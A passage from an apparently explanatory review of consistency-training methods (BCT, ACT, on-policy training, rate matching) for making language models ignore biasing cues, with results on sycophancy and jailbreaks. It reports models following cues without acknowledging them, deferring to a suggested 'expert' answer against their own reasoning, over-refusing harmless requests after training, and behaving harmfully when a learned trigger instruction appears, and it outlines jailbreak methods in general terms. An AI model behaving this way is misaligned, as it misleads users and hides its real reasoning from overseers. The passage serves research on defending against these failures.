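To find out whether the model needed examples of reasoning uninfluenced by cues, Chua and colleagues trained another version in which cues appeared only in prompts that asked for a bare answer. When this version reasoned step by step, its BRR ratio on held-out cues was 0.70, compared with 0.63 for standard BCT. This training therefore gave most of the benefit of standard BCT, though training on reasoning helped a little more.

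The researchers also rated how convincing the model's reasoning was when it supported the cued answer. They read responses to questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, without knowing which model had produced each response. Coherent but biased reasoning made up 27.2 percent of the original model's responses, 21.9 percent of the control's and 15.1 percent of the BCT model's. Incoherent biased reasoning, which contradicts itself or fails to support its conclusion, fell less, from 24.1 to 20.8 percent.

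The coherent cases matter more for training with human feedback. A rater who can't check the facts may find a coherent argument persuasive and reward it, which would teach the model to produce more like it. BCT avoids this problem because nobody has to judge whether the reasoning is correct.

### Where the effect stops

BCT failed most clearly at reducing the effect of option order. GPT-3.5 judged which of two responses followed an instruction better, then judged them again in the opposite order. Its verdict changed in 51 percent of cases before BCT and 49 percent after, compared with 48 percent for the control. Chua and colleagues suggest that BCT had little effect because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. There is also no neutral prompt to train toward, because two options always appear in some order.

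If the model sampled its judgments, though, some of the 51 percent could be noise rather than an effect of order. Judging also differs from the question answering that the model trained on, so the change of task may partly explain the failure.

Arguments for a wrong answer kept most of their influence too. The BRR fell only from 67 to 59, although each prompt said the user had no opinion on whether the argument was correct. Chua and colleagues think the model copies flawed steps from the argument into its own reasoning, whereas most of the other cues anchor it to an answer option. If so, the model has to notice that a step is wrong, not just ignore the argument's conclusion.

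The paraphrase test is closer to the framing problems discussed earlier. GPT-4 rewrote each of 600 questions in ten ways, using slang, typos, a different style or irrelevant context, and the researchers checked that the correct answer stayed the same. They then measured the entropy of the model's ten answers, which is 0 bits if all ten agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two options. A 7-2-1 split among three options would give 1.16 bits. The original model averaged 1.01 bits, and both the BCT model and the control averaged 1.10. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so lower entropy was possible.

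The control got worse by the same amount, so the increase probably comes from the additional fine-tuning, and training against suggestions neither helped nor hurt. A model can apparently learn to resist pressure toward an answer without becoming less sensitive to the wording of the question.

The variety of cues in training also made a large difference. Training with one version of the suggestion improved the BRR ratio on held-out cues from the control's 0.88 to 0.80, while training with the full set of paraphrases improved it to 0.63. This is probably because a model can learn to ignore one specific sentence, while 64 versions favor a rule that covers what they have in common. Wording may not explain the whole difference, because the full set also varied the position of the suggestion and included a negated form.

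It would explain much of this if the model had learned to discount anything in the prompt that points to an answer without giving a reason for it. Suggestions, squares and irrelevant facts all do this. An argument does give a reason, though a bad one, and a paraphrase doesn't point to any answer. But this rule doesn't explain everything. A wrong answer in the model's own earlier reply fits the rule as well as a suggestion does, yet it kept three quarters of its influence. In the betting examples, the only cue is a pattern, with no particular piece of text to discount, yet BCT reduced its effect from 34 to 25 while the control barely changed it.

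### What the training cost

BCT did little damage to ordinary performance. In a separate measurement, accuracy on neutral questions was 62.9 percent for the original model, 61.1 percent for the control and 61.5 percent for the BCT model. On MT-Bench, which rates open-ended responses out of 10, the BCT model scored 8.41 and the original model 8.35.

The larger drop in performance was on tasks that Chua and colleagues chose because they expected BCT to do badly on them. These tasks generally require the model to go along with something that looks like a user's mistake. Average accuracy fell from 52.4 percent to 45.0 percent, while the control scored 49.5 percent. The researchers hypothesize that a model trained to ignore misleading suggestions also starts to ignore instructions that look misleading.

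The separate results support this only in part:

| Task | Original GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a well-known saying with a different word | 71.3 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Use a familiar symbol or word under a new definition | 54.4 | 55.3 | 49.8 |
| Repeat a text exactly, including its small errors | 31.4 | 29.3 | 28.4 |

The drop on repeating errors, the most literal case of reproducing a user's mistake, is within the margin of error. The largest drop is on the sayings, where the control also lost 7 points, so about half of that drop is unrelated to cues. Still, BCT did worse than the control on all three tasks, which suggests that its effect generalizes beyond the trained variations. This generalization is unwanted because the instructions in these tasks are legitimate.

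Training on fewer BCT pairs seems to avoid most of this drop in performance. Chua and colleagues trained another model on 100,000 examples, of which only 2 percent were BCT pairs. Its BRR ratio on held-out cues was 0.66, nearly as good as the main model's, and it averaged 49.9 percent on the three tasks, about the same as the control. It still scored a few points below the control on the sayings.

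### Results on other models

Gupta and colleagues used the same family of cues on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but asked the models to answer with a letter and no reasoning. They took questions that the model answered correctly on the neutral prompt and counted how often a cue made it switch to a given wrong answer. BCT reduced these switches on both models when the cue was the suggestion used in training, by about three quarters or more on Gemma. On Llama, BCT had no measurable effect on switching for five kinds of cue held out of training, all taken from Chua and colleagues' data. The average switch rate changed by 0.05 percentage points, give or take about 4.

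The effect of the self-training control also varied by model. It produced about a third of BCT's improvement on the trained cue with GPT-3.5 and two thirds with Gemma, but it made Llama follow cues more often. A study of BCT without this control could therefore overstate the cues' contribution on one model and understate it on another.

Gupta and colleagues also varied where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. When the training data always placed it before the question, BCT removed most of its influence there on Llama, but the model followed suggestions at the very end of the prompt slightly more than before training. When the researchers spread the training suggestions over four positions, BCT also worked at the end, although its effect at the front fell by half on Llama. This looks like memorized invariance, with the model memorizing the position of the suggestion.

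A different training setup may reduce this dependence on position. In most of these runs, as in Chua and colleagues' experiment, the loss covered the prompt as well as the response, so much of the training went into predicting the questions. When Gupta and colleagues computed the loss on the response alone, BCT on Gemma depended much less on position, even though every training cue still came first. It also transferred better to held-out cues than any other method they tried on that model. But they also dropped the instruction data and raised the learning rate tenfold in that run, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

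Gupta and colleagues tested small models that answered without reasoning, and their training set had about an eighth as many questions as Chua and colleagues had pairs. Imran and colleagues used reasoning, and trained BCT on arguments for a wrong answer instead of suggestions. Llama-3.1-8B then followed held-out cues less often on average, unlike in Gupta and colleagues' test. GPT-OSS-20B showed no average improvement, mainly because it became more likely to stick with a wrong answer placed in its own earlier reply. Both models also became less likely to mention a cue when they still followed it. Imran and colleagues' own method largely avoided this problem. Irpan and colleagues have since used BCT against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and found that it worked better against them than matching internal activations.

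Later training can undo the effect if it rewards following cues. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a BCT model and several others, giving a higher reward for following a cue. All of them came to follow cues at similarly high rates, and the BCT model acknowledged doing so in 1 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for the baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning seems less harmful. Gupta and colleagues trained their models for 125 more steps on unrelated instruction data, and cue following rose about as much in the BCT version of Gemma as in the original model.

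## Matching internal activations instead of answers

BCT trains a model on the text of its responses without constraining how it produces them. In 2025, Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal activations on the cued prompt to match those on the neutral prompt. ACT did about as well as BCT on sycophancy and worse on jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues had expected it either to be too hard to train or to do much better than BCT, since a model that processes both prompts identically has no way to follow the cue.

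### The residual stream and activation patching

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, turns each token of the prompt into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

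$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + a_{\ell,t} + m_{\ell,t}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $a$ and $m$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. This running sum is the residual stream, and its values on a particular prompt are the activations that ACT compares. Attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so a cue at the start of a prompt can change the activations of every later token, but a cue at the end cannot change those of the question before it.

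Activation patching tests how a model's internal activations affect its answer. A researcher runs the model on the neutral prompt and records its activations, then runs it on the cued prompt and overwrites the new activations with the recorded ones. If the model returns to the answer it gave on the neutral prompt, the overwritten activations carried the influence of the cue.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues patched Gemma 2 2B's activations on MMLU questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Without patching, the model avoided the suggested answer 49 percent of the time. Patching one layer raised this to 65 percent, and patching every layer raised it to 86 percent. The user's suggestion can still influence the response through any unpatched layer, which is a reason to train on all layers.

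The 86 percent is about as high as this score can go. Gemma 2 2B gets 39 percent of neutral questions wrong, so even without a suggestion it would pick a randomly chosen wrong option about 13 percent of the time. Patching therefore removed nearly all of the suggestion's effect. This is not very surprising, because overwriting the whole prompt's activations is close to giving the model the neutral prompt. The test simulates a model with an ACT loss of zero, but it doesn't show whether training can reach that loss.

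### How ACT works

ACT tries to build the patched state into the model's parameters. Its loss is the average squared distance between two sets of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{L\,|S|}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{t \in S}\big\|h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x_{\text{cued}}) - h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x_{\text{neutral}})\big\|^2$$

$L$ is the number of layers, and $S$ is the set of tokens at the end that both prompts share. The target comes from the original parameters $\theta_0$ and stays frozen. Irpan and colleagues multiply the loss by 0.0001, because even small gradients from activations can change behavior a lot. Africa and Mani use the same factor and note that activations can reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more.

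Irpan and colleagues restricted training to $S$ because the model's behavior diverged when they trained on all token positions. Tokens in the cue have no counterpart in the neutral prompt, and only the shared ending lines up token by token. $S$ contains the whole question if the cue comes before it, but if the cue comes after, $S$ contains only the tokens that close the prompt. That may be a single end marker, which leaves ACT with much less to train on.

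This would also limit ACT on framing problems. The gain and loss versions of the disease problem have differently worded options, so their shared ending would be little more than the closing instruction. Han and colleagues say ACT's drawbacks include needing overlapping tokens and access to the model's internals. But ACT doesn't need responses, because it trains only on the model's activations on the prompt.

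### A near tie on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues compared the methods on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. They trained on questions from the same three collections as Chua and colleagues and tested on MMLU. For each method, they tried several learning rates and kept the run that best balanced resistance to suggestions with accuracy on neutral questions.

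The baselines included DPO and fine-tuning on "stale" responses, which Chua and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5. Irpan and colleagues argue that training on a fixed dataset can limit a new model to an older model's abilities and teach it outdated guidelines, whereas consistency training takes its targets from the current model. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the suggested wrong answer, with a margin of error of about one point.

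| Model | Original | Stale responses | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

On the Gemma models, ACT and BCT were never more than 2.4 points apart, and each led on some of the models when accuracy is also considered. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, BCT gained 3 points, while ACT gained less than one and lowered accuracy on neutral questions from 90.3 to 87.8 percent. The stale responses lowered Flash's accuracy far more, to 66.4 percent.

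Neither method came close to patching. ACT reached 64 percent on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 86 percent for the full patch. Both methods removed roughly a third to just over half of the suggestion's effect on the Gemma models, after adjusting for how often each model would pick the suggested option anyway.

### The trade-off on harmful requests

For jailbreaks, the neutral prompt was a harmful request stated plainly, and the cued prompt was the same request in disguise, for example as role-play. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the original model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. They then measured how often the trained model complied with new disguised requests, and how often it answered harmless requests that merely look harmful. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent:

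| Training | Complied with harmful requests (ClearHarm) | Complied with harmful requests (WildguardTest) | Answered harmless requests (XSTest) | Answered harmless requests (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Stale responses | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

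Averaged over the two tests of each kind, BCT cut Flash's compliance with harmful requests from 57.5 to 5.7 percent, but it also cut the share of harmless requests that Flash answered from 93.8 to 75.5 percent. With ACT, Flash still answered 88.3 percent of the harmless requests but also complied with 38.1 percent of the harmful ones. Training on both losses at once gave nearly the same result as BCT alone, possibly because the small weight on ACT let BCT's gradients dominate.

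The extra refusals probably come from the training data. Every pair called for a refusal, so a model could lower the loss by refusing anything that resembled a disguised request. Irpan and colleagues left out the harmless examples that developers normally add to prevent this, though some of their other BCT runs had a milder tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The exact increase in refusals is uncertain because the two sets of harmless requests have only 86 and 105 items. The stale responses, from the fairly recent Gemini 2.0 Flash, arguably gave the best balance in the table, so this task gives little support to the argument for fresh targets.

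ACT's protection varied greatly between models. Compliance on ClearHarm fell from 71 to 14 percent on Gemma 2 27B but only from 76 to 56 percent on Gemma 3 27B. BCT reduced it to 3.5 and 11 percent on the same two models. But ACT barely hurt the Gemma models' performance on harmless requests, where neither rate fell by more than two points on any of them.

### Similar behavior from different internal changes

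Since ACT and BCT had similar effects on sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues asked whether one indirectly did the same thing as the other. They tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B with each method. During BCT, the distance between activations on the neutral and cued prompts rose. During ACT, BCT's loss barely fell. The two methods therefore made the model resist suggestions through different internal changes.

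This is possible because the losses measure different things. The squared distance counts every direction in the residual stream, and most of them may have little to do with which option the model picks. BCT can change the few that matter while the rest drift. BCT's loss averages over every token of a response, so correcting the final answer may hardly change it.

ACT's target is the original model's activations, so the distance can rise even if BCT did not make the model process the two prompts more differently. This would happen if BCT shifted the activations on both prompts in the same direction, away from the target but still close to each other.

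### Matching feed-forward states and attention patterns

Gautam and colleagues extended ACT's approach to two other parts of the transformer. One of their methods matches the states inside each feed-forward block while keeping the block's weights fixed, so training can only change the information that attention delivers to it. The other matches attention patterns, which are how each attention head, one of several units in an attention block, divides its attention among the earlier tokens. The loss penalizes any change in that division when a cue is present.

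They trained five open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on 4,000 sycophancy prompts. The first two rows of the table give the BRR ratio (after training divided by before), and the last row gives how often models agree with views the user has expressed. All figures are averages over the five models.

| Measure | Original | BCT | ACT | Feed-forward matching | Attention matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
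| BRR ratio, held-out set | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| BRR ratio, MMLU | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.085 |
| Agreement with the user's views | 90% | 78% | 80% | 84% | 84% |

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT tied, but here BCT left the BRR unchanged at 52 points while ACT cut it to almost zero, even though both studies trained Gemma 3 4B and tested it on MMLU. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since Irpan and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each method. One pass through 4,000 prompts may also be too little training for BCT.

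The last row shows that the success was narrow. In this test, the user expresses a view instead of suggesting an answer to a factual question, and a model without sycophancy would score 50 percent. ACT and attention matching almost eliminated the effect of suggested answers, but the models still agreed with the user's view at least 80 percent of the time. BCT's average is slightly better, mainly because agreement fell from 92 to 46 percent in one model, Gemma 3 27B.

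The position of the cue limits these methods too. Gupta and colleagues trained ACT and attention matching with every suggestion placed before the question, then moved the suggestion. When it came at the very end of the prompt, both methods removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions, on both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Weaker cues at the front do not explain this, because even among cues that the original Llama followed about equally often in either place, ACT removed 82 percent of the effect when the cue came before the answer options and 17 percent when it came after them. New wordings made little difference as long as the cue came before the options, so the invariance the models learned extended to new wordings but not to new positions.

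### Do the internal methods learn the same correction?

Gautam and colleagues also looked at what each method changed inside Gemma 3 4B. For a method $m$, they computed the average shift in activations between the original and the trained model on the same 300 prompts:

$$\Delta^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{(m)}(x) - h^{(\text{original})}(x)\big]$$

They then compared the directions of these shifts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In a middle layer, the shifts from ACT, feed-forward matching and attention matching had an average similarity of about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the feed-forward output. The similarity between BCT's shift and these three was about zero in that layer and between −0.22 and −0.45 in a deeper one. A control model with ordinary instruction tuning also did not shift in the direction the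 three shared. Training on any one of the three internal losses also lowered the other two.

The researchers got causal evidence by patching, which means copying activations from one model into another. They used prompts where the original model picked the suggested answer and the trained model didn't. Copying a single residual-stream activation from the ACT model into the original corrected 78 percent of the answers, while activations from the BCT model corrected few. All four methods nevertheless act through the residual stream. When the researchers added a method's shift to the original model and then cancelled the resulting change at a later layer, the shift lost nearly all of its effect on the answer.

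The evidence is fairly strong that the three internal methods converge, but weaker that BCT finds a different solution, because BCT did not work on this model in this study. BRR went from 52.0 to 52.4 points on MMLU and from 43.6 to 41.8 on the held-out set. The distinct BCT direction may therefore reflect an ineffective fine-tuning run rather than a second way of resisting suggestions. The loss curves from Irpan and colleagues are better evidence on this point, since their BCT run did reduce sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B.

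Gupta and colleagues found a closer resemblance on a different model. They copied attention weights from the trained model into the original, one block of layers at a time, to see which layers held the correction. For ACT and attention matching, the correction was mainly in the layers before a small group of attention heads that carry cues to the answer. BCT showed the same pattern on Gemma-2-2B but not on Llama. Training reduced the cue information reaching these heads, but the model still used them. When a trained model still followed a cue, resetting the heads to their values on the neutral prompt corrected most of the errors, much as it had before training.

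### Failures that develop over a response

Gautam and colleagues also tested four problems besides sycophancy and jailbreaks, and BCT did better on these than the internal methods. In one, an attacker writes the start of the model's response so that the model continues in the same way. Because these words come after the prompt, they cannot change the prompt's activations, so a loss that compares those activations has nothing to correct. The attack raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 36 on Gemma 3 27B, but it had no effect on either model after BCT.

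Gemma 3 27B writes distressed-sounding responses more and more often when a user tells it for 20 turns in a row that its answer is wrong. Using another model as the judge, Gautam and colleagues rated 62 percent of its final responses in ordinary chats as highly frustrated, and 89 percent on math puzzles. BCT, using the model's calm responses to the original question as targets, reduced both figures to zero. The internal methods raised the figure for chats to between 85 and 90 percent. Their target was poorly defined because most of the conversation has no counterpart in the neutral prompt.

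Two results bear on how far BCT generalizes. The first concerns prompts in which a list of harmless biographical facts leads the model to answer as the person they describe. Gautam and colleagues trained a Gemma model on facts about one dictator and tested it on 44 figures, real and fictional. With 32 facts, the original model took on the identity of harmful figures 93 percent of the time. After BCT, it never took on the identity of any of the 44, and training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well. Feed-forward matching also stopped the role-play, but the model's safety score on harmless figures fell from 90 to 60 out of 100. However, the test's four questions were among the 19 used in training, so the model may have learned fixed answers to them.

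The second result is more convincing. Some models behave harmfully only when a particular instruction is present, because they learned the behavior alongside that instruction. Restoring the instruction made 29 to 40 percent of responses harmful on one dataset. After BCT with the instruction as the cue and fewer than 200 of each model's normal responses as targets, the rate fell to near zero. Paraphrases and indirect versions of the instruction, which the training did not include, then produced harmful responses at most 4 percent of the time. More training on ordinary instructions helped only partly.

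### Transfer from one task to another

Gautam and colleagues tested three of their trained versions of Gemma 3 27B on tasks the models had not been trained for, to see whether resistance to one kind of pressure carries over to another. BCT on jailbreaks reduced the average frustration score from 4.50 to 0.81 out of 10 and the effect of attacker-written openings from 52 to 34 points. The paper also reports that the BRR ratio for sycophancy fell from 1.00 to 0.42. But BCT on jailbreaks did not help against jailbreaks themselves, where the attack success rate went from 49 to 51 percent.

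The sycophancy figure may be mislabeled. The same column lists a ratio of 0.04 for feed-forward matching, but in the paper's detailed results that model's BRR fell from 0.267 before training to 0.039 after, a ratio of 0.15. The column may therefore contain plain BRRs for at least some models. If 0.42 is one of them, jailbreak training made the model more sycophantic, not less.

Transfer can also do harm. Feed-forward matching on sycophancy prompts raised the frustration score from 4.50 to 5.91. Training for calm under rejection also affected refusals. According to the appendix of Gautam and colleagues' paper, BCT raised the share of harmful requests the model refused from 49 to 87 percent, while the internal methods, trained on the same conversations, lowered it to between 34 and 39 percent. Shah, one of the researchers, also gives 49 and 87 percent as refusal rates in *gemma gets help mitigating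 frustration and self deletion*, a separate account of the experiment. Elsewhere, however, the paper gives them as rates of successful attacks and makes BCT its most prominent example of harmful transfer, explaining that a model trained to stay engaged under pressure will also engage with dangerous requests. The appendix is probably right, since it compares refusal rates for every version of the model, including 65 percent for a control with ordinary instruction tuning.

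BCT for calm had a different drawback. The model's average safety score rose from 53 to 63 out of 100 when biographical facts about a notorious figure came before the question, but fell from 78 to 48 when the same facts came after it. Ordinary instruction tuning accounts for about a third of that fall. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to cooperate with the user, and that facts placed after the question read more like an instruction to role-play the figure.

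## Training on the model's own samples and matching rates of choice

BCT and the internal methods take their targets from what the original model did with the neutral prompt. Two methods from 2026 instead let the current model answer the cued prompt, then correct the result. Han and colleagues' on-policy consistency training corrects the response token by token. Imran and colleagues' rate matching ignores the text of the response and corrects only how often the model ends on a given answer.

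### Why copying a fixed response can teach its wording

BCT sums its loss over every token of the label, but few of those tokens determine the answer. For example, a label might have 200 tokens and end in option D. If the model, given the cued prompt, predicts the reasoning with an average loss of 0.3 per token and gives D a probability of 0.4, the reasoning contributes about 60 to the loss and the final letter contributes 0.9. Raising the probability of D to 0.98 would make the model almost certain to answer D, but would lower the loss by only 1.5 percent. Training can lower the loss much further by making the model reproduce the phrasing of that one response.

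Training also differs from use. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the label, which came from a prompt without the cue, so it is never trained on what to do once it has started writing about the cue. In use, it has to continue its own text. Han and colleagues give an example from a version of Qwen3-8B that they fine-tuned this way. A question about the causes of lung cancer came with a line saying that a leading expert had picked option A. The model recalled a trial linking beta-carotene supplements to lung cancer and identified the right option, but then reasoned that it should go along with the expert and answered A.

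Han and colleagues see this as an example of supervised fine-tuning's general tendency to memorize. That is probably too strong. In work on reasoning, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can generalize as well as reinforcement learning, given enough data from a suitable source. In Gupta and colleagues' Gemma run with the loss on the response alone, BCT cut how often the model followed held-out cues from 55 to 19 percent, while rate matching cut it to 28 percent.

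The evidence that on-policy training protects a model's other abilities is stronger. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares fine-tuning with reinforcement learning across several tasks and model families. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, mainly because it trains on the model's own current samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which on-policy data accounted for the whole difference between the two approaches. BCT is only partly on-policy, because the model writes the labels in response to the neutral prompt and might seldom write them when it sees the cue.

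### On-policy consistency training

The method uses two copies of the model. Training changes one copy, called the student, and leaves the other, called the teacher, frozen. The student answers the cued prompt in its own words, and may follow the cue. The teacher writes nothing. It processes the neutral prompt followed by the student's response, which gives the probability that the original model would have assigned to each token if there had been no cue. Each token $y_t$ then gets a score:

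$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{cued}}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{neutral}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the teacher, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before $y_t$. The score is high when the student assigns a token a much higher probability than the teacher does, and training lowers the student's probability for such tokens.

Averaged over the student's own responses, the sum of these scores is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

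$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which comes first. On-policy consistency training minimizes the reverse divergence, with the student as $P$, while BCT minimizes the forward divergence, with the original model as $P$, apart from a constant that training cannot change.

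Suppose a question has two options, C and D, and the teacher picks C, the wrong one, with probability 0.02. A cue toward C raises the student's probability of picking it to 0.6. When the student writes C, the score is log(0.6/0.02), or 3.4. When it writes D, the score is log(0.4/0.98), or −0.9. The average over the student's samples is 1.7, and nearly all of the penalty falls on the student's actual mistake. BCT would instead train the model on labels that end in D 98 times out of 100, so the model would learn only indirectly that C is wrong.

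Both divergences are zero only when student and teacher agree exactly, but they penalize errors differently. If the teacher picks the safe program in the disease problem with probability 0.8, a student that always picks it has a reverse divergence of only 0.22. The forward divergence is infinite, because the student never makes a choice that the teacher makes a fifth of the time. A student trained on the reverse divergence can therefore favor one option more strongly than the original model does and incur only a small penalty. This is usually harmless on a factual question, but it distorts the rates of choice on a question of preference.

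Han and colleagues tested the method on three models that reason before answering. They trained on 14,222 pairs of prompts built from 4,998 exam questions, in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which each model picked the suggested answer. It also gives the BRR, which is that percentage minus the percentage on which the model picks the same answer without the suggestion, in percentage points.

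| Model | Picked it: untrained | Fine-tuned | On-policy | BRR: untrained | Fine-tuned | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Average | 15.4 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

On-policy training lowered the average rate at which models chose the suggested option from 15.4 to 8.1 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for fine-tuning. These figures understate the effect because the models would pick that option between 5 and 6 percent of the time without any suggestion, and consistency training isn't meant to correct that. On-policy training removed about three quarters of the increase caused by the suggestion, and fine-tuning removed a bit over two fifths.

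The test measures a narrow kind of generalization. Its 2,000 questions are new, but the cue is again a user suggesting a wrong answer, in 60 wordings with much the same styles as in training (opinions, hedged guesses, appeals to expertise). It includes nothing like the black squares or planted replies on which Chua and colleagues tested BCT. The suggestion was also wrong in every training pair, which could teach a model to reject suggestions instead of ignoring them. The results show no sign of that, since all three models still picked the suggested option slightly more often with the suggestion than without it.

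Some of the on-policy models' advantage may also come from extra data rather than from fresh responses. They sampled four new responses for each pair, while the fine-tuned models were trained on one response per question, reused for every cued version of it.

### Jailbreaks and lost abilities

For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests disguised as, for example, role-play, with the plain version of each request as the neutral prompt. On new requests with the same kind of disguise, the two methods worked about equally well, and neither let through more than about 4 percent of the requests. They then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. Each attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for getting harmful answers. It trained on 15 requests and then had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 others.

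The paper gives conflicting figures for the fine-tuned models under this attack. They withstood it 87 percent of the time according to the abstract, but the attacker succeeded on 87 percent of requests according to the introduction and on about 5 percent according to the results section. The appendix lists attack success rates of 16.9 percent for Qwen3-4B, 12.0 percent for Qwen3-8B and zero for gpt-oss-20b. These are probably the most reliable figures, since they correspond to whole numbers of requests (14, 10 and 0 out of 83) and come with margins of error. The attacker succeeded on 0, 1.2 and 0 percent of requests against the on-policy models, and on at least 94 percent against the untrained ones.

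On the two Qwen models, fine-tuning worked about as well as on-policy training, except when someone searched for disguises that would defeat it. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning taught more of the surface features of the training examples than on-policy training did. The zero for gpt-oss-20b is much weaker evidence, because fine-tuning had ruined the model. The table gives percentage scores on three general tests after jailbreak training.

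| Model and test | Untrained | Fine-tuned | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, science (GPQA-Diamond) | 40.9 | 39.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 89.2 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, following instructions (IFEval) | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 80.8 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, following instructions | 84.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
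| gpt-oss-20b, science | 62.6 | 3.5 | 57.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | 90.6 | 6.8 | 88.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, following instructions | 74.1 | 10.2 | 62.1 |

On-policy training did better overall, but Qwen3-8B still lost 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics, nearly as much in mathematics as with fine-tuning. The phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title does not describe that result. Sycophancy training caused smaller losses. In that training, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on the three tests after fine-tuning and at most about 7 after on-policy training.

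The fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b probably collapsed more because of the training recipe than because of BCT. Han and colleagues fine-tuned it for five to nine passes over 100 requests, at ten times the learning rate they used for on-policy training on the Qwen models. They do not describe mixing in ordinary instructions. Chua and colleagues did mix them in, and their BCT model lost only about a point of accuracy on neutral questions.

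A third task tests transfer to new subjects. The teacher's prompt includes a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and the student has to give the warning without having seen the fact. Training covered medicines, chemicals, cybersecurity and the safety of older people, while the test covered animals, children and the outdoors. On-policy training beat fine-tuning on two of three models and tied on the other. On Llama-3.1-8B, it also made the model refuse some harmless questions. The result is encouraging evidence that on-policy training generalizes, but this task teaches the model to bring up knowledge it already has, which is a different skill from ignoring a cue.

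### How rate matching works

On-policy consistency training still compares whole responses, so it constrains wording as well as choice. Imran and colleagues argue for constraining the choice alone. For each question, their method samples 128 responses to the cued prompt and 128 to the neutral one. It then counts how often each set ends on the option that the cue favors. Call the cued rate $p$ and the neutral rate $p_{\text{ref}}$. Each response to the cued prompt earns the reward

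$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if that response picks the favored option and 0 if not.

Suppose the model picks the favored option in 40 percent of responses to the cued prompt and 5 percent of responses to the neutral one, a gap of 0.35. A response to the cued prompt that picks the option gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the model less likely to pick the option. As the gap closes, both rewards shrink to zero, and if the cued rate drops below the neutral rate, their signs flip, so the method does not reward a model for opposing the user.

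This reward has a simple justification. When the parameters change, the rate changes by

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\big[(T - p)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{cued}})\big]$$

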